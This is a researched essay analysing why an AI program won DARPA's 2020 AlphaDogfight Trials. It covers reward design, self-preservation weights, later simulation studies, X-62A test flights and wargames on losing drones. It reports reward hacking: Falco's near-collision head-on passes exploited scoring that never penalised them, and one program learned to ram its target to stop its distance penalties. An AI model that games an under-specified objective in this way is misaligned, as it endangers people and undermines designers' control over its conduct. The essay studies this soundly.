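Falco then faced a pilot whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, "Banger". He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He sat in a chair with replica controls and saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the result as 5–0. Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) gives it as 15–0, which probably refers to gun attacks. In an article for The War Zone, Colin Price, who commanded a Navy fighter squadron, counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by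 the pilot.

The first four fights ended quickly, around the merge, the point where two approaching aircraft pass each other. "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," Banger said before the fifth, according to The Next Web. He then changed tactics, turning hard out of Falco's path and dragging the fight down towards the hard deck. He lasted longer but still lost. The five fights took about ten minutes in total.

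### How the scoring rewarded a head-on pass

The simulation represented each aircraft's gun as a narrow cone extending 3,000 feet from the nose, with no simulated bullets. An opponent in the cone and at least 500 feet away lost health for as long as it stayed there, without anyone having to pull a trigger. The cone reached only one degree to each side of the nose, which allowed an aiming error of about 35 feet at a range of 2,000 feet.

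The formula for the damage appears in a paper by Lockheed's team, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second is

(3000 − d)/2500.

This is 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. Closer than 500 feet, it drops to nothing.

Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at a constant closing speed of v feet per second, and one keeps the other in its cone throughout. Each foot of the approach takes 1/v seconds, so the total damage from 3,000 feet down to x feet is (3000 − x)²/(5000v). An aircraft that stays in until 500 feet deals 1250/v, while one that breaks off at 800 feet deals 968/v, about 23% less. Starting health affects how many passes a kill takes, but not this ratio.

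| Part of the approach | Damage dealt | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 2,000 feet | 200/v | 16% |
| 2,000 to 1,000 feet | 600/v | 48% |
| 1,000 to 800 feet | 168/v | 13% |
| 800 to 500 feet | 282/v | 23% |

The last 300 feet make up 12% of the distance but account for almost a quarter of the damage, and they are also the most dangerous. Going closer than 500 feet earned no points, but an aircraft still aiming at its opponent at that distance has hardly any time left to avoid a collision. Two aircraft flying head-on at 500 miles per hour each would cover the 500 feet in about a third of a second.

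That danger seems to have carried no penalty in the simulator. Pope and colleagues say that a fight ended when time ran out or an aircraft's health reached zero, and that an aircraft could lose health to gunfire or the hard deck. They do not mention collisions. The simulator's built-in reward counted only the damage an aircraft dealt and deducted nothing for damage it received. A program trained on that reward alone would have had an incentive to survive only because a destroyed aircraft can't do any more damage. Teams could add their own rewards and penalties, and at least two did.

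### The case that Falco won because it had nothing to lose

Falco usually opened by turning towards its opponent at once and flying at it with the gun on, veering off at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported passes within 100 feet of a collision and concluded that Falco "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts". American training rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun attacks from angles too close to the opponent's nose. This is partly to prevent accidents and partly because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine.

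Banger's explanation was similar. He told Aviation Week that the training rules build habits, that he might not be comfortable steering towards something he could hit or taking a shot from head-on, and that "the AI would exploit that". Price said a pilot has around three seconds for a head-on gun attack and must divide attention between tracking the target, judging the shot, firing and avoiding a collision. He thought the program spent no time on avoiding a collision.

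The best evidence for the claim comes from Pope and colleagues, whose Lockheed program lost the final. They report that in most of its fights with Falco, Lockheed's aircraft did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Falco was left with only a little health. Lockheed's program scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, where each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it appeared to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. When Lockheed's aircraft survived the first exchange, it could generally gain and keep the better position.

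This is close to what the worked example predicts. Suppose both programs aim perfectly and one breaks off at 800 feet. The other deals 1250 units of damage for every 968 it receives, or 29% more. If the starting health were between those two figures, a single pass would destroy the aircraft that broke off and leave the other with less than a quarter of its health. The simulator counts that as an ordinary win, but in real life the winner would be a badly damaged fighter flying through debris, and any pilot aboard would have good reason to consider the tactic insane.

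### Falco's training gave weight to its own loss

Ben Bell, who led the development of Heron's program, Falco, told Sandboxx News in *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that Falco placed equal emphasis on damaging the opponent and minimising its own risk. He added that it would take a 51% chance of a kill in a neutral merge.

Those two statements fit the earlier rule that an attack is worthwhile when its expected gain exceeds the expected harm from losing the attacker. Suppose a kill adds 1 point and losing the program's own aircraft subtracts k points. Suppose also that an aircraft that commits to the merge either makes the kill, with probability p, or is lost. Committing is then worthwhile when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If a loss matters exactly as much as a kill, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%, just under Bell's figure. If k is 0, the program should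 accept any chance of a kill, even 5%. A pilot who minds being killed ten times as much as they value a kill should wait for a 91% chance.

By Bell's account, Falco's self-preservation was much weaker than a person's would be in a real aircraft, but well above zero. He also said Heron could adjust Falco to give its own safety higher priority.

Falco's behaviour near the ground supports him. Hitting the hard deck counted as a loss, and Heron's earlier programs did it in almost half of defensive situations. Bell told Aviation Week that the company concentrated on reducing that to zero for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to exploit the old weakness, but Falco stayed above the deck. Where the rules penalized destroying the aircraft, the training produced a program that avoided it. Near misses apparently carried no penalty, and Falco flew as if they didn't matter.

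No one programmed the head-on attack either. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, described a simple reward based mainly on how directly the aircraft was pointing at its target and how far away the target was. The company trained Falco in a league of 102 programs for the equivalent of 31 years of flying. Darcey thought ordinary manoeuvring had begun to produce draws because all the programs had learned to keep an opponent from settling in behind them. Programs that opened with a head-on shot won more often and so survived the selection.

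A draw was worth little in that league. In real combat, a pilot who turns away from a bad fight and flies home has saved an aircraft and a life, but in the trials, a program that turned away could at best fly for 300 seconds without winning. The contest's rules had therefore removed much of the value of caution before any program started to learn.

### Lockheed's more cautious program also beat a pilot

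The reward for Lockheed's program included a self-preservation term that anyone can inspect. The program consisted of three separately trained sub-programs, one for getting behind the opponent and two for shooting, and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The selector earned up to 5 points when its aircraft had the opponent in its gun's line of fire and lost up to 5 when its aircraft was in the opponent's. There were smaller penalties for pointing away from the opponent, and another penalty for flying too low.

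The reward for shooting and the penalty for being shot at had equal weights but applied over different distances. The reward faded out below about 1,000 feet, while the penalty held down to about 400 feet and also extended beyond 3,000 feet, where the guns did no damage. The table applies the published formulas to two aircraft pointing exactly at each other.

| Distance | Damage per second in the contest | Lockheed's reward for its own shot | Lockheed's penalty for the opponent's shot |
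|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 feet | 0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| 2,000 feet | 0.40 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 600 feet | 0.96 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

A nose-to-nose exchange broke even at 2,000 feet. At 800 feet the selector lost almost 5 points for staying in it, although the contest's own scoring was close to its maximum at that distance. The program broke off at about 800 feet, as the penalty would lead one to expect.

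Some of this came from self-preservation and some from a poor copy of the scoring rules. If the reward for shooting had held its full value down to 500 feet, it would have offset the penalty for almost the whole approach. Pope and colleagues suspect two other causes. During some of the training, they multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the program more practice at close quarters. With that much health, neither aircraft is destroyed in the first exchange, so preparing for the next one is worthwhile. The program also couldn't observe its opponent's health, so it would let a nearly destroyed opponent go. Either problem could make a program misjudge how long the fight will last, even if it had no incentive to survive.

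Lockheed's two shooting sub-programs offer a small test of whether boldness helps win fights. The aggressive one was rewarded more for close shots than distant ones, and its rewards also put more weight on avoiding close shots. The conservative one's rewards treated all distances within their range alike, which made it dodge harder. Each sub-program fought 100 times against each of 13 versions of the full program. The conservative one won 401 of its 1,300 fights and the aggressive one won 355. This is mild evidence that boldness doesn't help, but it reveals little about Falco's tactic because both sub-programs' rewards faded below 1,000 feet.

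Lockheed's program is the hardest case for the popular explanation. It was heavily penalised for being shot at and tended to break off early, but Pope and colleagues report that it won its own match against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, the same score as Falco's against a human. Its developers recommended it as a wingman for situations in which "self-preservation is paramount".

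The head-on attack was still relevant. Lockheed's program also took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side in that match, and it exploited the pilot's mistakes in positioning. Both programs used an attack that American pilots don't practise, but they differed in how long they stayed in it.

### Banger was not afraid of dying either

Neither side could die in the simulator, so it was the wrong place to see whether fear of death separates people from machines in a dogfight. Banger risked only embarrassment on a live broadcast, but he brought habits from flying real aircraft, in which a collision kills two people.

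Those habits come from peacetime rules as much as from combat. Price explains that the Navy prohibits head-on gun attacks in training because of the risk of collision, so most pilots never get used to making them. The training rules don't apply in war, although debris is still a danger. A pilot who has followed those rules for 2,000 hours brings his air force's concern for its aircraft and crews into a game that doesn't reward it. In this sense, self-preservation did handicap Banger through his training.

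It is less clear how much this handicapped him. Javorsek said that both aircraft were routinely violating the limits on distance and angle. If he meant the fights with Banger, then Banger was already flying well outside his rules. Banger had also watched Falco's earlier fights and could change his approach between his own, while the rules barred the programs from learning during the event. By the fifth fight he had found a way to survive the merge, but Falco then beat him in a turning fight, the kind that pilots train for constantly. Darcey told Overt Defense that Lockheed's program had also declined the head-on pass in some of its fights with Falco, and that Falco had then got behind it and shot it.

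### Aim, information and the headset

A head-on attack is only worth making if the shots hit. Price said a head-on shot would have a low probability of hitting for a human, even without the training rules. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), DARPA's commentator Justin Mock credited Falco with "superhuman aiming ability", and Fortune (2020) also listed aim among Falco's strengths. DeMay and colleagues attribute the win to highly accurate shooting against Banger, who was using tactics like those he would use in a real F-16.

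Bell attributed the accuracy to smooth control. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many of its competitors seemed to adjust theirs fifty times a second. The slower rate forced Falco to commit to a steady path that would keep the opponent inside the cone. In the fights with Lockheed, Bell said, both aircraft were pointed at each other and doing damage, and Falco gained an advantage in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's nose slipped off target.

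That is a little hard to reconcile with Lockheed's 7% lead in shots. The two accounts are consistent if each new alignment counted as a shot, because an aircraft with a wobbling nose would then record more shots than a steady one. Otherwise, distance probably mattered more than Bell suggests.

In the worked example, staying in until 500 feet instead of 800 raises the damage dealt by 29%. If both aircraft stay in, but one is on target 90% of the time and the other 50%, spread evenly over the approach, they deal 1125/v and 625/v, so the more accurate one does 80% more damage. These accuracy figures are only illustrative, but they show why flying more boldly would not have saved Banger. A pilot with ordinary aim who copied Falco's approach would have given Falco a longer shot at him and gained little in return. In a head-on pass, giving little weight to one's own loss helps mainly the better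 marksman.

Falco's aim depended on perfect information. It received the opponent's exact position and direction many times a second, and never had to find the other aircraft or guess its speed. Darcey conceded that this was a great advantage. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the opponent is doing from tiny changes in the tilt of its aircraft. Banger had to do this through a headset. The organisers tried to compensate with a display of distance, angle and closing speed, an arrow towards any opponent out of view, and a red flash when he was under fire. Even so, the Georgia Tech team pointed out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality, and that the result might have been different in a familiar setting (GTRI, 2020).

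The simulator's lack of g-forces, the crushing loads of a tight turn, helped Banger, so it does not explain why he lost. In the fifth fight both aircraft turned at 9 g for a long time. Price once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then went home for a nap. In a real cockpit Banger would have had to bear that load, so the same fight would have favoured the machine even more.

Falco was also good at ordinary flying. Price admired how little speed and height it wasted in its turns, and the engineer Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, thought humans never had a chance because whoever can fly longest at the edge of an aircraft's limits wins. But Javorsek wondered whether the programs had exploited "some weird digital artifact" in the simulator. The simulated gun might be one such artifact, since it did damage simply by being pointed at a target, with no bullets to travel and no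 need to aim ahead of a moving target.

Some of these rival explanations cannot account for Falco's 16–4 win over Lockheed's program, which had equally exact data on its opponent's movements and was not limited by a headset or g-forces. The remaining explanations are Falco's better aim, its tendency to stay closer to its opponent, and Lockheed's errors in training.

### What survives of the claim, and how to test it

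Much of the claim holds for the fights against Lockheed. The first exchange decided most of them, and Falco usually won it narrowly by pressing on past the distance at which its opponent gave up. A difference of up to 29% in damage could easily decide an exchange that close. But "indifference" is still the wrong word, because Falco's training weighed its own loss about equally with a kill, and the contest did not penalize near misses or debris.

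Aggression explains much less of the machine's win over Banger. Its readiness to fly at him probably explains why the first four fights were so short, but not why he never landed a shot, why he lost the fifth fight after escaping the merge, or why a more cautious program beat another weapons instructor (or conceivably the same one) by the same score. The machine would probably have won more slowly without that aggression, through its aim and information.

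The pilots' practical conclusions hold whichever side of this argument is right. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him in combat against a single enemy. Darcey saw a problem with the same behaviour in a team, because a human won't fly such passes, and a program that relied on its wingman to do so would respond badly when the wingman didn't.

Breaking Defense reported that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try it. Results from more pilots would help show whether Banger lost only because he flew badly that day, but finding out why Falco won would require tests that change one factor at a time.

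The obvious first test is to vary the penalty for the program's own loss. Heron's training could produce several versions of Falco that differ only in the weight on that loss, k, set for example at 0, 1 and 10. Further versions would lose points for passing within 500 feet of the opponent or flying through its debris. Every version would fight the same group of pilots. If Falco won because it took risks that could destroy it, its win rate should fall steeply as these penalties rise.

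A second set of fights would keep the penalties unchanged but add random error to Falco's aim until it was on target no more often than a good pilot. Making its information about the opponent less precise would be a separate change, since better information and steadier aim are different advantages. The pilots would need weeks of practice in the headset beforehand, including head-on attacks with no safety bubble. If practice alone closed most of the gap, the pilots' training rules would be the main explanation for it.

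Lockheed came close to running the part of this test that needs no pilots, but all 13 versions of its program in the paper included a penalty for being shot at. Setting that penalty to zero in one version, and extending the reward for shooting to distances as short as 500 feet in another, would separate the effect of self-preservation from the effect of a badly designed reward. Thousands of fights against an opponent like Falco would take only computer time.

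Fights with people are scarcer, and five are too few to measure much. A program that wins only 55% of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. Distinguishing a version that wins 95% of its fights from one that wins 80% would take roughly 75 fights for each, against many different pilots.

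## Later simulations and test flights in which the aircraft must survive

Since 2020, researchers have used simulations to try new ways of including survival in a combat program's reward function, and the US Air Force has let machine-learning programs fly real fighters, which must return safely. The simulations are better evidence of how penalizing the loss of an aircraft changes tactics. The flights are good evidence that such programs can stay within safety limits, but very little evidence of whether they fight better than pilots.

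### One program to fight and another to escape

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues used a separate program for self-preservation. Each simulated fighter aircraft had one program for fighting and another for escaping. A third program, the "commander", decided which of the two had control. The aircraft fought in teams on a flat map, at close range and with exact information about one another.

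The fight program earned 1 to 2 points for a kill, with more for an attack from behind. It lost 2 points if an opponent shot down its aircraft, 2 for shooting down a teammate and 5 for leaving the map. Being shot down therefore counted one to two times as much as a kill. By the rule that fitted Falco's 51% threshold, this program should commit to an all-or-nothing exchange only when its chance of winning exceeds a cutoff between 50% and 67%, depending on the angle of attack.

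An even exchange of head-on fire should never be worthwhile under this scoring. If both aircraft have the same chance h of hitting, the fight program can expect at most 2h − 2h = 0 points, and less when a kill from the front earns under 2. Yet the penalty did not keep the program out of head-on exchanges, which caused most of its remaining losses. It may have had no better option by then, since an aircraft that turns away at close range exposes its tail to its opponent.

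The escape program started at zero and could only lose points, under the same penalties. Its aircraft could still shoot, but a kill brought no reward. Selmonaj and colleagues also tried adding 0.1 points for every time step the aircraft spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents and deducting 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres. With these changes it survived for slightly less time, apparently because the bonuses outweighed the penalty for being shot down. That penalty was 2 points, which the aircraft could recover in 20 steps at a safe distance, and a fight could last 300 steps. A penalty's effect therefore depends on the other rewards available.

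The escape program, whose only goal was survival, flew against the best version of the fight program. It lost no aircraft in just over half of the fights with up to three aircraft on each side, but it lost aircraft more often in larger fights.

Selmonaj and colleagues tested 16 versions of the commander, each in 1,000 fights of three against three. The commander earned 1 point for each kill and lost 1 point for each of its own aircraft destroyed. Most versions differed in what the commander could observe or choose, and some also earned small bonuses for ordering an attack from a good position or an escape from a bad one. The opponents switched at random between fighting and escaping, and fought about three-quarters of the time. A team won by destroying the whole opposing team, and the fight was a draw if both teams had survivors.

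| Version of the commander | Orders to fight | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best version | 87.1% | 63.7% | 16.2% | 20.1% |
| Without the bonuses for good orders | 82.2% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| Unable to choose which opponent to attack | 71.1% | 53.5% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Watching three opponents instead of two | 84.9% | 48.2% | 26.3% | 25.5% |

The eight versions that could choose their targets ordered their aircraft to fight 87% of the time on average, and the other eight did so 74% of the time. The first group won more often (56% against 48%) and drew less often (24% against 30%), but the two groups lost about equally often (20% and 21%). Escaping more often seems mainly to have turned wins into draws. The comparison is rough because being able to choose a target is itself an advantage.

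Selmonaj and colleagues also removed the opponents' option to escape. When the opponents always fought, the best commander's win rate fell from 64% to about 50% and its losses rose. Opponents without self-preservation were more dangerous, although the escapes they gave up had been random and probably of little use.

None of the 16 versions changed the number of points lost for a destroyed aircraft, but a separate experiment changed the penalty for being shot down by a teammate. In the original scoring, the aircraft that fired lost 2 points and its victim lost nothing, while in the alternative both lost 2 points. Friendly fire became rarer under the alternative, but so did kills and losses in general, and more fights ended in draws. The original scoring gave better results overall. Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve performance in combat.

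These results support the idea that cautious aircraft win less often. They don't show whether the caution is worthwhile, partly because team results leave out how many aircraft the winners lost. A win with one survivor out of three counts the same as a win with no losses, though the difference would matter a great deal to the Triton's owners and hardly at all to someone launching $35,000 drones.

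### A program that learned to ram

In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) left self-preservation out of the reward function. Their simulated aircraft carried one missile. It had to chase a target, keep it within 15 degrees of the aircraft's direction of flight for five seconds, and launch. The target flew straight, weaved or circled, and never shot back.

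The program could earn points only by hitting the target with a missile, which was worth 800. It lost points for being far from the target, pointing away from it, flying too high or too low, and launching the missile. It earned nothing for bringing the target down by ramming it, but it also lost nothing for its own destruction.

The best versions of the program hit the straight and weaving targets with a missile every time and the circling one 96.5% of the time. The program also learned to ram. Li and colleagues regard the missile as the correct choice and point out that it earned more points, but they don't explain why ramming appeared. A likely reason is that the program lost points at every step for its distance from the target, and a collision reduced that distance to zero. If a collision also ended the fight, it stopped the penalties.

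Falco's near misses in 2020 followed a similar pattern, since that contest's rules did not penalize them. Evidently, a program can find a dangerous tactic even when the tactic itself is not rewarded. A penalty for losing the aircraft would have distinguished ramming from firing a missile here, because the aircraft survives a launch but probably not a collision. The designer of a one-way attack drone, however, would want the program to discover ramming.

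### Dogfights with pilots aboard

In September 2023 a machine-learning program flew the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified for testing software, against a crewed F-16 over California. The fights were part of Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA programme that the AlphaDogfight Trials had prepared for. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a little over a second from colliding if that was their closing speed.

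Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the program, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that a learned program can fly aggressively near another aircraft without alarming the people responsible for it, though 21 flights is a small sample. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, having no interventions would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 13% per flight. The Air Force was confident enough to put its secretary, Frank Kendall, aboard for a mock dogfight in 2024.

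It is less clear whether the program kept to the training rules. Colonel James Valpiani, who then commanded the Test Pilot School, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* that trust in this programme meant compliance with the "well-codified norms" that pilots learn. He added that the programs sometimes behaved in ways the testers had not expected. He judged a program by whether it achieved the aims of a fight while complying with the norms, but he did not say that the programs had always done so.

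Officials withheld the ratio of wins to losses for "national security reasons", and DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won missed much of the point of the tests. Defense One also reports that he acknowledged that gaps remained between simulation and flight.

The scores could have helped to settle the argument about Falco, which gained its advantage over Lockheed's program in 2020 in the last few hundred feet of a head-on pass. If both aircraft over California had to turn away at 2,000 feet, a program with no penalty for its own loss would fly much the same pass as one with a heavy penalty, because neither could gain by staying in longer. If the machine kept winning under those limits, that would suggest its advantage came from aim, information or manoeuvring, and would count against the idea that machines win because they lack self-preservation.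 If it kept losing, that would suggest that Falco had needed to get closer, or that its perfect information had mattered more than anyone admitted.

Limits that bind both sides also make the flights a poor guide to war, since they remove the very tactic in dispute.

Valpiani said that engineers could load new software while the X-62A waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between several versions of a program between fights without landing. Researchers could therefore use real aircraft to run the test suggested for Falco in a single day, comparing versions that differ only in the penalty for losing their own aircraft. Safety limits would still rule out the closest passes, but the versions might differ in when they attacked, how long they stayed in a losing fight and how often they gave up a good position to escape.

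### Missile evasion, live sensors and outside limits

In late 2025 the X-62A flew with a program designed solely for self-preservation. The project, Have Remy, paired students at the Test Pilot School with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's research arm. The aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and the program took evasive action without the pilot touching the controls. According to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), the head of Skunk Works said the response was meant to "keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft". He thought the same program could fly an uncrewed aircraft or serve as one of several tools for a pilot.

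Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the program learned from billions of simulated missions in hours, and that the students then tried it in an F-16 simulator before flying it through more than 100 test points. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or measurement, so the figure isn't a count of missiles dodged. The company says the program behaved in the air much as it had in simulation, but gives no success rate. Any success rate against a simulated missile would depend on how well the simulation reproduced a real one.

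Have Remy resembles the escape program in Selmonaj and colleagues' study. In both, survival is a separate skill that something else can switch on. This could suit an air force that has yet to decide how expendable its aircraft are. The owner of an expensive aircraft could switch evasion on at the first warning, while the owner of a cheap one might leave it off until the aircraft had released its weapons.

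Falco had depended on being told exactly where its opponent was. The X-62A had less of that advantage in April 2026, when its program used live data from an infrared sensor in a pod to find and intercept a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. An intercept only brings the aircraft to its target, where a fight would begin, so neither this number nor the 100 test points meas­ures combat skill.

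Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel project that month that tested safety rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Limits enforced by separate software work differently from a penalty in the reward function. A program that loses 5 points for flying too close to another aircraft will still do it to gain 6, whereas separate software can block the command however many points the program would gain.

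An air force could therefore fly a program with no penalty for its own loss safely for years under strict limits. If commanders loosened those limits in a war, the program might start making attacks it had never made in flight. A program with the penalty would probably change less, because its caution would not depend on the limits. Safe test flights are therefore weaker evidence of wartime behaviour when the safety comes from external limits.

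### Longer ranges and empty cockpits

By September 2026, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA's next aim was combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German software company Helsing had already begun testing AI for such combat. In May and June 2025, Helsing's program Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter in three flights with a pilot aboard, the last against another crewed Gripen. Centaur manoeuvred for long-range shots and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

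At such distances, the main danger to an aircraft that presses its attack is the opponent's missiles rather than a collision. If the aircraft keeps flying towards its opponent after launching a missile, it can go on guiding that missile, but it also moves deeper into the range of the opponent's. Turning away early is safer but makes a hit less likely. As at the bridge, the choice is between a close attack and a distant one, and the penalty for loss should strongly affect it. This choice is also much safer to test than a head-on gun attack, because the missiles can be simulated and the aircraft can stay miles apart.

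The US Air Force is fitting ordinary F-16s for such tests under a project called VENOM. DARPA (2026) reported in July that a computer program was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot aboard who could retake control with a switch. The equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the Air Force can convert standard aircraft instead of relying on the single X-62A. More aircraft would also allow more fights. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the work at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in war.

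The aircraft described so far all had people in them. On 26 October 2026, two uncrewed FQ-44A Fury aircraft, built by Anduril, flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range and carried out coordinated air-combat manoeuvres, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). They used Hivemind, software made by the American company Shield AI. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the manoeuvres as tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot had directed an FQ-44A a few weeks earlier.

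The October flight tested coordination and did not pit the two aircraft against a pilot. The Air Force could eventually allow passes that it would never permit in the X-62A, at least between two uncrewed aircraft, if it were willing to lose some of them. But an aircraft that its owner describes as expendable in war can be hard to replace during development, when there are only a few and each has taken months of work. The first uncrewed fighters may therefore fly more cautiously in tests than their successors would in combat.

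## Wargame and survey experiments on the loss of uncrewed aircraft

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a former US Air Force officer, used wargames and surveys to study how the loss of a crew affects the decision to retaliate after an enemy shoots down an aircraft. Some military planners faced a shootdown that killed a crew, while others faced the same shootdown with nobody aboard. Players and survey respondents retaliated less when the enemy had destroyed only a machine, but they were also more willing to start an operation that put no crew at risk. Uncrewed aircraft may therefore make retaliation less likely but operations more common, so neither finding settles how they affect the risk of war.

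### Seven teams and one shootdown

The games took place on 17 November 2017 at Harvard and at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. As Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, describes them, 28 people with military experience played in seven teams, each representing a planning cell at a US air operations centre. They ranged from enlisted soldiers to a colonel, and half had worked with drones or air defence. Lin-Greenberg grouped them by rank and then drew teams of three to five at random, so that each had senior and junior members. (Four people who turned up without registering became a team of their own, so chance did not decide who was on that one.)

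In the scenario, a fictional US ally called Dakastan disputes a border region with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died. The rest of the text was identical. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for its commander, and no opposing team replied.

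In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) let players propose any plan. To compare the plans, he ranked military strikes as more escalatory than a show of force, and a show of force as more escalatory than a diplomatic protest. He also searched the note-takers' records for signs of motives such as anger, worry about looking weak, or a wish to destroy the enemy's missiles before they could be used again.

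| Response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Troops sent into Katunia to recover remains or wreckage | 0, though one team would consider it "if easy" | 2 |
| Only diplomacy, threats or military posturing | 4 | 0 |

All four teams that lost a drone responded. One moved later flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another threatened sanctions, gave future drones a fighter escort and promised armed retaliation if it happened again. A third sent a diplomatic protest, put US forces on higher alert and flew another reconnaissance mission, and the fourth flew a show of force. Most of these teams worried about looking weak, which Lin-Greenberg had not expected. Their players also joked often, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" On the teams whose crew died, nobody joked like that, and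 the colonel announced that "the gloves are off".

All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft planned strikes and none of the four that lost a drone did, but seven teams is a small sample. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to order strikes anyway, all three would have landed in the crewed group by chance one time in 35. The split is also slightly less clear than it appears in the table. One of the three teams planned to hit only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. If only the two teams that planned strikes on Katunia's military facilities count, the chance that both would land in the crewed group rises to one in seven. Lin-Greenberg also reports in his dissertation that one of the drone teams had agreed to destroy the missile site before it changed its mind and settled for a show of force.

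His accounts of the games also differ over the drone's wreckage. In one 2019 article he wrote that no team had taken steps to recover it, but in the dissertation that year he wrote that two teams had planned to ask for it back. In the 2022 article he wrote that one team would ask for it back and another had considered a military operation. These differences don't change the main result, but they show that summarising half an hour of conversation takes a lot of judgement.

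A bigger difficulty is that the two versions of the scenario differed in more than whether anyone was aboard. The crewed version also involved four deaths and a more expensive aircraft, since an MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator about $4 million. The price probably mattered little, because the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned it. The deaths plainly did matter, and the games cannot show how the players would have responded if the crew had parachuted to safety.

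### When the pilot survives

In October 2018, Lin-Greenberg asked 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges how the United States should respond after a rival shot down a reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. Some officers read that the aircraft was a Global Hawk, a large drone, and others that it was a U-2, a crewed spy plane, whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. They chose from five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. He asked 1,609 members of the American public nearly the same question, telling half of them that the rival was militarily weak and half that it was strong. The table combines both halves of the public sample.

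| What the rival shot down | Officers choosing a show of force or airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public choosing a show of force or airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Global Hawk drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

The bottom two rows give the most informative comparison because nobody died or was a prisoner in either. Among the public, with about 400 people in each row, support for a military response was 16 points higher when a pilot had been aboard. If the five responses are scored from 1 to 5, rescuing the pilot closes only about 30% of the gap between a dead pilot and a lost drone, and the other 70% comes from somebody having been in the aircraft.

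The officers' answers show the same pattern, but each row includes only 19 to 21 officers. Ten officers wanted a military response after the rescue and seven after the loss of the drone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 article, Lin-Greenberg reports a similar survey of 158 US officers. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

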